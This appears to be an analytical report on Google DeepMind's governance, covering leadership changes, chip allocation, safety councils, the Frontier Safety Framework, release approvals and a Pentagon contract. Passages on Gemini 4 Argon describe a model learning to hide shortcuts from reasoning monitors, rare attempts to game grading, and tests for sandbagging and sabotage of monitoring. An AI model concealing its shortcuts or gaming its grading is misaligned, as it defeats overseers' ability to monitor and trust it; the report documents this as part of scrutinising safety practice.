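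OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* gives a less flattering account. It summarizes a Financial Times report that drew on a dozen people, and says the change came after executives grew frustrated with Hassabis. He could also have wanted to leave the job himself. But the two people close to him may not know what his superiors thought of him, and a dozen sources should have a better view of Google's side.

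The accounts agree more closely on when Hassabis gave up control of training. Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year before August 2026. Two said that Hassabis began handing management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023. Hassabis wrote that the models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while".

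The reshuffle probably changed few training decisions immediately. Its main effect was that Hassabis could no longer step back in. As chief executive, he could have taken over a decision about a dangerous model from his deputy, even if he rarely looked at other training decisions.

Google does not appear to have changed these roles since August. It has released Gemini 4, which was still in development when Kavukcuoglu took over.

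### Who gets the chips

A model can't be trained until somebody assigns chips to it. Google uses its TPUs to train models, run its own products and serve cloud customers, and it doesn't have enough for all three. In July 2026 Pichai told financial analysts that Google would keep expanding its infrastructure to relieve the shortage.

The cloud business has a strong claim to the chips. Its revenue had grown 82% in a year, according to Albergotti, while Alphabet's spending on equipment had pushed its free cash flow, the cash left after paying for operations and equipment, below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004. Chips that serve paying customers bring in money straight away, while those that train a model do so only later, if the model is good enough.

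If a block of chips were free for three months, the cloud division could state how much it would earn by renting them out, and the Gemini team could roughly estimate how much a better coding model would earn. A team that wants to study why models deceive their users would have no revenue to point to, although its work might matter more if the next model turned out to be dangerous. Whoever divides the chips would have to give that team a share for reasons other than money, or it would get very little.

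Google hasn't published how it divides them. Since Alphabet records the cost of developing general models at group level, a dispute between the laboratory and the cloud division presumably goes to someone who oversees both, most likely Pichai. Kavukcuoglu can then decide how to use the laboratory's share.

A source told Cai that senior leaders in the cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their tensions with the laboratory over TPUs. Kavukcuoglu, rather than Hassabis, was already their main contact there, and he had a reputation for paying more attention to commercial uses. The leaders may have expected more chips, or only someone easier to deal with. The claim comes from one source and describes what they hoped, so it isn't evidence that the laboratory has since received a smaller share of the chips.

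Google had good reasons to want one person in charge. Gemini had many project leaders, and two of Cai's sources blamed disagreements among those leaders, along with the shortage of chips, for leaving too few resources for coding. A single decision-maker can settle such arguments quickly. But a researcher who fails to persuade that person has fewer other leaders to ask for computing power.

### The push on coding

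Coding is the clearest example of a training priority that changed under commercial pressure. An engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google neglected its models' ability to write software because it was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with OpenAI on chat. Anthropic and OpenAI concentrated on coding, and companies turned out to want models that could program and carry out long tasks by themselves.

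Even so, Google's Gemini 3 model overtook its competitors in November 2025 and led OpenAI to declare a "code red" of its own. Mallaby told Axios in March 2026 that the big surprise was how effectively "Google plus Demis counterpunched". But Anthropic and OpenAI moved ahead again within a few months. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, but internal tests showed it behind its rivals in coding and other areas, and it had still not appeared when Hassabis stepped down.

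Google's spokesperson acknowledged that the company had to improve at coding and agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions towards a goal. An engineer said coding was now in "big focus" at the laboratory.

If the engineer is right, Google neglected coding partly because it was protecting Search, which was also a commercial priority, though a poor one. The episode suggests that Google's existing business was already shaping Gemini's training while Hassabis ran the laboratory, at least a year before he gave up his title.

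### Brin's influence

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, has no executive title, but several accounts describe him as one of the most influential people in Gemini's development. He stepped back from daily work in late 2019 and returned to the office after ChatGPT appeared. By 2023 he was there three or four days a week, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lichtenberg cites. In February 2025 he told employees in a memo that sixty hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity.

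Hassabis said in February 2026 that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming", and called the founders' return fantastic. In April 2026, after Anthropic previewed a powerful model called Claude Mythos, Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that the laboratory had to move faster. He also urged key staff to commit fully to Gemini. One of Cai's sources said Brin backed Kavukcuoglu, and according to OODA Loop's summary, the two men sit at neighbouring desks in Mountain View.

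Engineers compared Hassabis unfavourably with Brin. One told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on", but reported never seeing Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google's spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, regularly visited Mountain View and covered both time zones. The remark may reflect where the engineer sat as much as how hard Hassabis worked. But Brin's presence helps explain how he gained influence, since people who are present can settle many small questions that never reach a chief executive.

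Unlike any other volunteer, Brin has also had enough votes, together with Page, to replace Alphabet's board. An executive who turns down one of his suggestions knows this, even if Brin never mentions it. According to one of Cai's sources, he has used the implicit power of a co-founder to steer resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI makes better AI without human intervention. A model would design a change to how its successor learns, write the code, run the experiment and keep the change if it worked. The successor would then do the same, perhaps faster. Most of these steps require coding ability, so Google's push on coding serves this aim as well as its customers. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which of the two a given training run was for.

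People who worry about AGI have long regarded this process as one of the most dangerous things a laboratory could attempt, because the models might improve faster than anyone could test them. Supporters can answer that rivals are working on it anyway, and that the same methods could speed up safety research. Either way, putting more chips into it is one of the most serious training decisions Google could make. If Cai's source is right, a man with no formal responsibility for the laboratory has been influencing that decision.

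The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one anonymous person. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement or make him available for an interview. The source describes a push for resources, which doesn't show how many chips the work received. There is much better evidence for Brin's presence at the laboratory and his wish for speed, including Hassabis's on-the-record statements.

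### Research outside Gemini

Under Hassabis, the laboratory pursued a wider range of research than its rivals did. Some of it, such as AlphaFold in its early days, had no obvious connection with Google's business. This breadth depended on senior people who protected it. Three people told Cai that staff who reported to some of the leaders leaving in August 2026 had unusual freedom to do research not directly related to training Gemini. The most prominent departures included Dean, who left to start his own company, and Oriol Vinyals, another of Gemini's original technical leaders.

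Google did not immediately explain what would happen to their teams and projects. Some employees feared that the laboratory would lose more of its protection against commercial interests. Axios reported that Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription company, thought Hassabis had put more weight on other research than on coding. Shipper's example was world models, systems that learn to predict how an environment will change. He was commenting from outside Google, and Google did not attribute the change of leadership to delayed models.

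There is some evidence that Hassabis had resisted commercial pressure before. A 2025 Reuters investigation, which Cai cites, found that he had worked against some projects that might have brought Alphabet revenue or a better position in the AI race. In one case, DeepMind held exploratory talks with the investment company BlackRock about using AI in financial trading. The trading project went on for years, but former colleagues said Hassabis didn't make it a priority, and it faded away.

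In another case, around 2019, Hassabis turned down an approach from OpenAI. Accounts of the proposal vary, but two people said that whichever laboratory came close to AGI would have told the other, and the laboratories would then have worked together. OpenAI reportedly wanted to keep either side from cutting corners on safety. Google may have lost a valuable partnership, but the refusal is a poor example of a scientist defending safety against profit, because Hassabis seems to have preferred to keep control of the research himself.

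Hassabis's allies at Google rejected the idea that he neglected the business or thought too much about long-term science. The success of Gemini 3 in late 2025 is a good argument for their view. Depending on his judgement, the same freedom to refuse could protect basic research, block a profitable product or keep a competitor out of a safety decision.

Google denies that it has taken this freedom away. Its spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California, promised continued research autonomy, and told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the laboratory's leadership would stay in London.

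Three engineers who spoke to Nolan, and the dozen people behind the Financial Times report, described a shift of power to California. On who decides what to train, Google's own description of Kavukcuoglu's job supports them more than it supports the denial. Google says he has the final say, and he works in Mountain View and reports to Pichai. The denial's claim that most of the leaders work in London is easy to accept, since Hassabis wrote that he would keep working from the laboratory's new offices there, but the final decision can still be made in California.

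Research autonomy is harder to judge because the spokesperson didn't define it. Researchers may be free to choose their questions and methods but unable to get the chips they need. A better test would be what share of its computing power Google gives to work that doesn't improve Gemini, and whether Google cuts that share when a rival releases a better model, but Google doesn't publish this figure.

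## Who decides whether a model is released, and on what safety evidence?

Kavukcuoglu has the final say on Google DeepMind's major decisions, and releasing a new model is among the most important for safety. A committee normally considers the release first. According to Google's February *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum inside the laboratory "approves model releases". That description doesn't name the forum's members or explain what happens when they disagree. Kavukcuoglu can presumably overrule them.

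Applications built on a model go through launch reviews separate from the forum's, some carried out by a central group of risk experts. A Google product can therefore still be waiting for approval after the forum has approved the model it uses.

### The review councils

Several councils also review the laboratory's work, but their powers are less clear. Google created the Advanced Technology Review Council to settle the hardest cases under its 2018 AI Principles. Senior Google executives held most of the seats. The council is almost certainly the board that Hassabis told his staff about in April 2021, when he announced that the independence talks had ended. Because its members ran the business, they could block a project but were not an independent check on the company. Google did not mention the council when it described its governance forums in February 2026, so it may have closed the council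 or merged it into another body.

Google DeepMind has had two councils of its own. In March 2026, its *Responsibility & Safety* listed Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council. This council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Google DeepMind describes the council's role as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams, which doesn't sound like a power to reject their work. Google can also change the AI Principles, and last did so in 2025.

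Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies extreme risks from future systems and makes recommendations on safety measures, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Legg reportedly also sat on the ethics board, which, unlike this advisory council, was supposed to control DeepMind's AGI technology.

Either council may no longer exist in this form. Google DeepMind is slow to update its website, so a council's appearance there is weak evidence that it still meets. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google decided in August to move about 90 responsibility staff out of the laboratory, which may have affected the council that King co-chaired.

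The AGI Futures Council is the most senior of these bodies. It makes recommendations to Google's senior management and Alphabet's board on the long-term risks and benefits of AGI, and its members come from those same two groups. Some of Alphabet's directors don't work for the company, which gives the council a little of the outside membership that DeepMind's founders wanted. But Page and Brin have enough votes to replace those directors, and the council has no stated power over a release.

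| Body | Members | Remit | Power to block a release | Still in place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Model releases | Yes | In February 2026 |
| Advanced Technology Review Council | Mostly senior Google executives | Hardest cases under the AI Principles | Probably, when it was active | Unclear |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by Ibrahim and King | Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations | None stated | In March 2026; unclear since |
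| AGI Safety Council | Led by Legg | Extreme risks from AGI | None stated | In March 2026; unclear since |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior managers and Alphabet directors | Long-term effects of AGI | None; it recommends | In February 2026 |

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Much of the safety evidence for a release comes from tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for finding and handling severe risks from its most capable models. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* is dated 17 April 2026.

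Google first identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way, which it calls a critical capability level. There is one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one for cyberattacks and one for manipulating people. A model reaches the weapons level, for example, if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to increase the expected harm "at severe scale".

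Two more levels concern AI research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one when it could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. These levels are directly relevant to the recursive self-improvement that Brin has reportedly been promoting.

In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control. Google does not say how many deaths or how much damage would make harm severe rather than significant, so two careful reviewers could easily classify the same model differently.

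Google then runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each critical level. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power, because a user who has them might get more out of it than a tester who only types questions. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to allow for progress between full assessments.

A new frontier model needs a full assessment before its first release outside Google, except for low-risk releases such as a trial with a few trusted testers. A later version needs one only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This avoids repeating weeks of tests for a minor update, but it also means Google decides whether a later version gets a full assessment.

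When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyses the danger and writes a response plan, which usually involves stronger protections. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), because a thief could remove any safeguards. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and closing the accounts of people who abuse it. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level, it may plan to change the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the test was too easy, but an outsider can't tell whether Google changed the threshold for that reason or for its own convenience.

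Google next estimates how much risk remains after these protections. If the model has reached a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can release the model to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable".

The decision depends partly on what competitors have already released. If attackers can already use another company's model that is equally good at cyberattacks and refuses few requests, Google's model would add less danger, so Google may accept weaker protections. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every laboratory follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the others.

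The framework also restricts release much more than training. If a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, Google must judge the deployment measures adequate before outsiders use it. Google can keep developing the model without those measures, but only if it judges the security of the weights adequate. For models that speed up AI research, the approval rule also covers risky uses inside Google, such as letting the model automate that research.

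### Who approves a release under each version?

The first version of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) set out tests and protections but didn't assign approval to a particular body. Under version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), when a model crossed an alert threshold, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council would review and approve the response plan. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically check how the laboratory was applying the framework.

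The framework named the councils in February 2025, but by September Google had removed their names. In version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), "the appropriate governance function" decides whether a safety case is good enough, and version 3.1 uses the same phrase. The phrase could refer to the Launch Review forum, one of the councils or a group led by lawyers. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that Tom Lue, the laboratory's general counsel, was also its head of governance in early 2025.

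Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance. In it, Google claims to have a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure", with responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". Google also says it has legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for passing problems upwards, but it doesn't identify who receives those problems.

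The second quotation closely follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to define clear responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation". Google may therefore have written the section mainly to satisfy regulators. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that Google still doesn't explain "who can block a deployment" or what happens when internal teams disagree. The review considers the new version of the framework an improvement overall, because it catches some risks earlier and requires stronger security.

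Because the wording is vague and Google keeps no current public list of the responsible bodies, nobody outside the company can check whether the right people approved a release, or notice if Google moves the decision to someone with more interest in a quick launch. Google could argue that councils change in every reorganisation and that a safety policy shouldn't need rewriting each time, but it could easily keep such a list on its website.

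Two smaller edits also weakened Google's commitments. In version 3.0, Google said it believed its process would "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks. In version 3.1, it dropped "reliably" and replaced a promise to update the framework at least once a year with a promise to review it that often. Both changes may simply be more honest, since no process is certain to work and a review may find nothing to change.

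### Can an outsider stop a release?

No outsider is known to have the power to veto a release. For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. These testers can find dangers that Google missed, and ignoring a serious warning would embarrass Google, but Google decides whether a warning should delay the launch.

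In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a closer research partnership with the institute that includes access to its proprietary models, data and ideas, and joint work on monitoring how models reason. This should make the institute better at recognising a dangerous model, but it doesn't give the institute the right to block its release.

If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google will "aim to share relevant information" with government authorities where this would help safety. This is not a firm commitment, and Google also decides whether a risk is unmitigated.

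The European Commission has the strongest outside power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a company that refuses. These powers date from August 2026 and cover only the European market. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so it would normally act after a release.

Google, rather than Google DeepMind, answers for safety disclosures, but its framework doesn't name a registered company. The GovAI post points out that the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its duties on the developer that trained the model. The EU code binds the companies that sign it, and Google has signed. Google DeepMind is a unit within the group, not a company that a regulator could fine. DeepMind Technologies Limited is a company, but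 it sells research to its sister companies and doesn't release Gemini. The company responsible under both regimes is therefore most likely Google LLC, the main American operating company. It can probably use largely the same documents for both, since METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted a sample framework based on the EU code and SB 53.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to everyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests, according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card, which reports a model's tests and limits, because the release was "experimental".

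The word "experimental" described how finished the product was, not how many people could use it, and it had no bearing on whether the model could help with a cyberattack. Google's current framework would leave less room for this argument because it exempts only small, private releases from the full assessment. But the exemption concerns only testing, so a company can still test a model thoroughly without publishing the results.

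Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the missing card appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at international meetings. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, Google had committed to publicly disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to being open about its risk assessments. A spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". PauseAI notes that Google did not answer when Fortune asked directly whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in the tests.

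Google published the model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and later expanded it. The 9 May version, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), said a detailed technical report would follow only after the 2.5 models became generally available. That report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, twelve weeks after the public first got the model.

In the technical report, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level, and that it was speeding up work on protections. The framework then in force required a response plan for any model that crossed that threshold, approved by bodies such as the laboratory's councils. People who used the model in its first weeks, before the report came out, could not have known that this rule might apply to it.

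In August 2025, sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and warned that releasing the model without details of its safety testing set a dangerous precedent. The signatories included Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

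Google defended its testing of the model, but the parliamentarians' main complaint was about transparency. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication, and Google could have said so. But safety information is most useful to people deciding whether to use or restrict a model, and for three weeks they had to take Google's word that it had done the tests.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google published its evidence for Gemini 4 much sooner. On 30 September, it announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) that the model would be "rolling out soon". Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on 13 October. About two hours later, Google published a post on safety and security, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

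The longer document from that month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has more than ninety pages. Google assessed the model against each kind of critical level and the newer tracked levels, and had independent testers examine the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. In the weapons tests, Google also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested or was deliberately performing badly, because a model that hides what it can do could otherwise pass every test.

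Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although the model was automating parts of the work with people still involved. A substantial acceleration would have put Gemini at a critical level and required a safety case. The finding is unusually hard for outsiders to check, because Google can base it partly on records of its own progress, and the report's section on AI research has no part on independent testing, unlike the sections on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

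Dragan and Popa describe a mistake that bears on how far anyone can trust such evidence. Google often reads a model's written reasoning to check whether it is taking improper shortcuts. In one training run, Google accidentally penalised that reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because it had partly learned to stop mentioning them. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

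Google deserves credit for disclosing this, since few outsiders could have discovered it. It also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading. Readers can use such details to judge where the evidence is weak, which they could not do if Google had said only that the model passed its tests.

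Publishing on the day of release still leaves outsiders no time to object before the public gets the model. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. No such law applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its faster publication since then may reflect the new requirement rather than a greater willingness to disclose.

Nobody is publicly on record as having approved Gemini 4 Argon. Under the process Google described in February, the Launch Review forum would have approved the release. If the model had reached one of the framework's levels, the "governance function" would also have had to accept the remaining risk. Kavukcuoglu's name is on both release announcements. Most likely, the forum approved the model and Kavukcuoglu either agreed or chose not to intervene.

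If so, the executive responsible for catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI also made the final decision on whether the model was safe enough. A reviewer who wanted to delay Gemini 4 would have had to convince Kavukcuoglu, who had perhaps the most to gain from releasing it. He may well judge such questions carefully. Hassabis had the same conflict of interest when he ran the laboratory, and so do the heads of other AI companies.

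### Does integration speed up releases?

A laboratory may release models faster when its parent company controls it more closely. Google needs new models for its products, and a launch can raise revenue or calm investors. Pichai and Hassabis promised that merging the two laboratories would speed up progress. After the merger, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card, which is consistent with this view.

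For years, Google was slow to release chatbots from Google Brain, a strong laboratory it fully controlled. Researchers there described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, but Google did not release even a demonstration, citing the difficulty of making it safe and free of bias. Its successor, LaMDA, reached only a limited group of testers in 2022. Google also had a business reason for caution, since a chatbot that invented facts could damage trust in Search.

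DeepMind, which was more separate from Google's products, made the same choice. It published research on its own chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022 but didn't release it to the public. Both laboratories held back, so a laboratory's separation from the parent company can't explain much of the difference between Google and OpenAI.

Google sped up its releases after ChatGPT came out because it feared losing users. It opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, a month before it announced the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain. Closer control of DeepMind therefore couldn't have caused the initial speedup, though the merger may have helped Google keep up the pace.

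Holding back also made later caution harder, because a company that delays its researchers' work may lose them to one that won't, and then have to compete with the same product. Noam Shazeer, one of Meena's creators, left in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Shazeer later returned to help lead Gemini and then left for OpenAI.

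In 2026, four insiders told Cai that bureaucracy still made Google slower than nimbler rivals to release models. Google declined to comment. The insiders were explaining why Google had fallen behind, so they may have given too much weight to management and too little to the quality of the models. Any owner might have delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro after its poor results in internal tests.

Integration can also slow a release by adding approvals. An independent laboratory could put a finished model online after its own review, while Google has to prepare the same model for products with billions of users and take each product through its own launch process. Some of these steps protect the public, and others mainly protect Google's brand or settle disputes between departments. Cai's sources complained about bureaucracy in general and, as far as Cai reports, didn't blame the safety tests. Google could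 become faster by cutting layers of management without touching its safety reviews, but executives under pressure to catch up may not distinguish much between the two.

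## Who decides what the models may be used for?

Military work shows most clearly what became of Google's promises to DeepMind, because the founders reportedly made a ban on it a condition of the 2014 sale. Under pressure from its employees, Google later adopted a public ban on some of this work, but dropped it in February 2025. In April 2026, it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

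### From a ban to a balancing test

Google's public ban resulted from its involvement in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking Pichai to end the company's involvement, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google decided not to renew the contract. The news agency AP reported that Pichai published a set of AI Principles days later.

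The 2018 version of Google's *AI Principles* listed applications that Google would not "design or deploy". These included weapons, other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone do so, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". This ban was narrower than the one DeepMind's founders had reportedly wanted, because it didn't prohibit other military work. Google also warned that the list "may evolve" and gave employees no vote on changes.

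According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), DeepMind, its three founders and Jeff Dean signed a separate public pledge that year to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Alex Turner worked on AI safety at DeepMind until June 2026, and his essay is the most detailed inside account of what happened to these promises.

Google's cloud contracts soon made such promises harder to keep. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement to supply cloud services to Israeli public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that neither company may shut down the services or deny them to a particular government body. Google has said that the work isn't directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. But if Google can't refuse to serve a particular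 ministry, it has little means of enforcing rules about what that ministry does with the services.

About 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 that urged the company to drop its military contracts. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* notes that the public learned of the letter on 23 August, when TIME reported it. The signatories wanted Google to find out whether military clients were using DeepMind's technology and to set up a new governance body, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. Google had taken no decisive action by the time of TIME's report. The requests suggest that the people who built the models didn't know who was using them and saw no existing governance body as adequate, ten years after Google had promised an ethics board.

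Google dropped its list of banned applications when Manyika and Hassabis (2025) announced new principles in *Responsible AI* on 4 February 2025. They reasoned that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had since published common standards. They also thought democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security".

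Only the national security argument explains why Google would drop a ban on weapons. The common standards also cited, from bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, guide safe AI development but don't replace such a ban.

The 2025 version of Google's *AI Principles* requires "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google decides on specific projects by asking whether the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. The 2018 principles applied that test to technologies likely to cause overall harm, and also included bans on weapons and surveillance that Google removed in the 2025 version.

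Hassabis later told staff that the principles hadn't changed, according to Turner. He may have meant that Google had always weighed benefits against harms, which is true but incomplete. Turner replied that a principle is meant to bind people in advance, even if breaking it later seems worthwhile. Turner is right that the change on weapons was substantial, because by 2025 employees could no longer point to a sentence that a weapons contract would break, as they could in 2018. They could only argue that Google had weighed the benefits and harms badly.

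Google turned down some weapons work under the new principles. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Manyika and Hassabis had written that Google would consider whether a project needed specially built technology or used its general-purpose, widely available technology. The drone project would have needed specially built technology, while Gemini is general-purpose. That difference could explain why Google refused one contract and signed the other within about three months. But it's a poor guide to danger, since an army can also use a general-purpose model to help choose targets.

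### What the Pentagon agreement allows

Google amended an existing contract with the Department of Defense on 27 April 2026. The text is not public, so the details come mainly from The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also cites a source who confirmed the "all lawful use" terms. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) says that classified networks handle work such as mission planning and weapons targeting.

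| | 2018 principles | 2025 principles | 2026 agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google "will not design or deploy" them | No ban; "appropriate human oversight" | Gemini "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Surveillance | None that violates international norms | No specific ban | Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
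| Other uses | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks where harm is likely | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Any lawful government purpose |
| Who judges a particular use | Google | Google | The US government |
| Who put their name to it | Pichai | Manyika and Hassabis | Nobody in public |

The limits on surveillance and weapons are worded as things the models "should not" be used for, and experts quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, think they place no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google has no veto over lawful uses, according to the source behind Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The surveillance limit covers only domestic surveillance, so it does not protect people outside the United States. Even within the United States, legal experts told Nolan, the government can lawfully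 buy personal data from brokers and have an AI system analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance.

Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, understands this to mean that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that stops the government from doing something lawful. If he is right, a model's trained refusals are no more reliable as a limit than the contract's wording.

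Turner's most important objection is that Google can't apply its own test under the agreement. Google can't judge whether the benefits of a use outweigh the harms without knowing what the use is, and the Pentagon won't report its classified operations to Google. An ethics review could catch the drone contest because its purpose was in the title. In the April agreement, Google approved a whole class of uses, most of which it will never hear about.

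The same secrecy weakens the protections in Google's Frontier Safety Framework, some of which depend on monitoring how people use a model. Managers assured staff that the Pentagon would get access only through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. A provider can normally scan those requests. Turner guesses that Google instead supplies servers that run Gemini inside an isolated military network. If he is right, nobody at Google can check the model's written reasoning for signs of deception, and the military would need its own trained people to do it.

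It isn't known who gave the final approval. Turner writes that Pichai signed the deal, though he may only mean that Pichai was responsible for it. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the deal to employees. There is no report that Hassabis had to consent, although he was still chief executive of the lab that built the model. He may have supported the agreement anyway. He had co-signed the 2025 principles, and he told TIME that year that he didn't think he had compromised on military use.

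### Google's case, and what other laboratories did

Google publicly defended the agreement as ordinary support for national security. It said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI laboratories and technology companies that supply the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). In a memo, it told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so. Google could also argue that refusing would have achieved little, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. The Pentagon announced agreements with Google and six other companies, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

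This argument supports signing some agreement more than it supports signing this one. OpenAI also accepted "all lawful use" but says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios. Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's gave none, though he cautioned that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee. OpenAI's agreement still led to customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google signed about two months later, on terms that look weaker, and attracted less criticism.

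Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In response, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the designation (Urwin, 2026, *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*). Anthropic kept its limits, but its competitors supplied AI without such limits for use on classified networks.

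Google had reason to fear similar treatment because it held many government contracts and faced antitrust cases. Turner listed both in a memo to senior managers explaining why he expected Google to give in. They told him not to worry. His reasoning also applies to the laboratory's position more generally. A government has more ways to put pressure on a parent company with many businesses, and the company then has to weigh the laboratory's promises against interests that have nothing to do with AI.

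Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms he wanted. But Google could then have walked away, and he thinks a refusal by a second large company might have encouraged others to refuse. That is possible, but OpenAI had already signed by the end of February, so by April Google could no longer have prevented the Pentagon from finding a willing supplier.

### What the staff tried

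Turner's campaign began in January 2026. He reasoned that Google could ignore a petition from a hundred engineers but not a handful of people it couldn't replace, so he concentrated on Dean. About 250 employees signed an internal petition to Dean. In March, Dean and other Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

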